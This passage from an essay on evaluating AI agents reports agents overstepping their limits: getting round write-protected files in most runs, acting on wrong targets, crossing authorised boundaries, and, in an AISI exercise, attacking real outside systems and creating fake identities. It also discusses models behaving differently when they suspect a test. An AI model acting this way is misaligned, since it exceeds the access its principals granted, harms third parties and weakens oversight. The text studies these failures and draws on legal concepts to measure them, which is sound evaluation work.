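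The wording of the prompt can change how often an agent oversteps its authority. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it did so in 17.1 per cent of matching runs when Qu and colleagues removed that passage. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves with ordinary users should leave most limits unstated, as those users do.

A vague prompt makes the instruction code uncertain. In the write-protection test, the three models each got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, but an agent could reasonably have taken the locked file for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing such files, DeepSeek and Terra stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still got round the protection in 13 runs. Those 13 runs count as "forbidden", whereas most of the earlier ones count as "not addressed". The results for DeepSeek and Terra don't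 prove that they are safe, since a model that breaks the rule 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of 100 clean runs.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of vagueness by writing 32 versions of each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. Some versions left the action unclear, some the target, and some made it clear that a mistake would affect a shared system. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Warnings about shared systems hardly made them more cautious.

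In the paper's main result, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. This is a share of all runs according to the abstract, but a share of the runs in which the agent acted according to the introduction. If an agent acts in 50 of 100 runs and oversteps in 30 of them, its rate is 30 per cent by the first method and 60 per cent by the second. An agent that often stops to ask questions can look much worse by the second method.

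An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks the victims aren't real. Lim and Neo used real sessions to reduce this problem. In 5 of their 900 runs the model wondered whether the situation was artificial, and in none did it say outright that it was being tested. These counts are reassuring, but they include only suspicions that the model wrote down.

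Graders disagree most when they have to decide what the user would have wanted. Three people who checked 106 changes from SABENCH reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times. In VeriHarm-Bench, agreement on whether a task was a fair test was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ExploitGym's judges did much better because their question is mostly factual. One judge matched the expert labels on all 58 transcripts tested, and the other matched them on 56. In both errors, the judge credited an agent with using the assigned vulnerability when it had used another.

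Stricter rules improve agreement but still require judgement. In Lim and Neo's test with questions, a human reviewer disagreed with the AI judge in three of ten cases, all involving edits to comments or notes. The judge had applied the rules correctly, since they counted any edit to a file, but many users wouldn't mind such edits. If graders disagree about whether 5 of Agent A's 20 side effects were permitted, the evaluator should report a range of 15 to 20 per cent.

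The last common error is to treat a harm as unforeseeable because the evaluators did not foresee it. AISI's statement that the agents' activity went to "an extent and severity we did not anticipate" is evidence of what AISI expected, but a careful evaluator might have expected more. The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters, although he was writing afterwards. The fake identities were harder to predict than an attack on a real system, which was a foreseeable risk of giving hacking agents internet access. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

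### What to take from the law

The rules on actual authority are useful for the instruction code because they allow for implied permission. SABENCH allows for almost none, and its program flags a comment on a linked support ticket even in an office where every employee would be expected to add one. A human coder could consider the office's customs, but the coding would be somewhat less consistent.

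In law, whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described, which is a reason for evaluators to choose the level of detail before a test. For AISI's test, "the agent attacks a system outside the exercise" would have been about right.

Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents, is a good way to judge safeguards. SABENCH tested three models with an instruction to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The instruction is probably worth the lost completions for an agent that can email customers, but probably not for one that sorts a private calendar.

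Evaluators should depart from the law where its rules exist to decide who pays. A failed attack is still evidence about the agent, even though a negligence claim requires damage. Purely financial losses should count in full, even where the law limits compensation for them. An evaluator can leave a doubtful case as doubtful instead of having to decide, as a court does, whether something is more likely than not. Somebody else's weak security shouldn't improve the agent's score, even if it would reduce the operator's share of the damages.

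Whether the agent recognized a limit matters more in an evaluation than in most civil claims, because it helps a developer decide what to fix. An operator may cite a prohibition as evidence of having taken care, while an evaluator considers the agent's act worse because of it.
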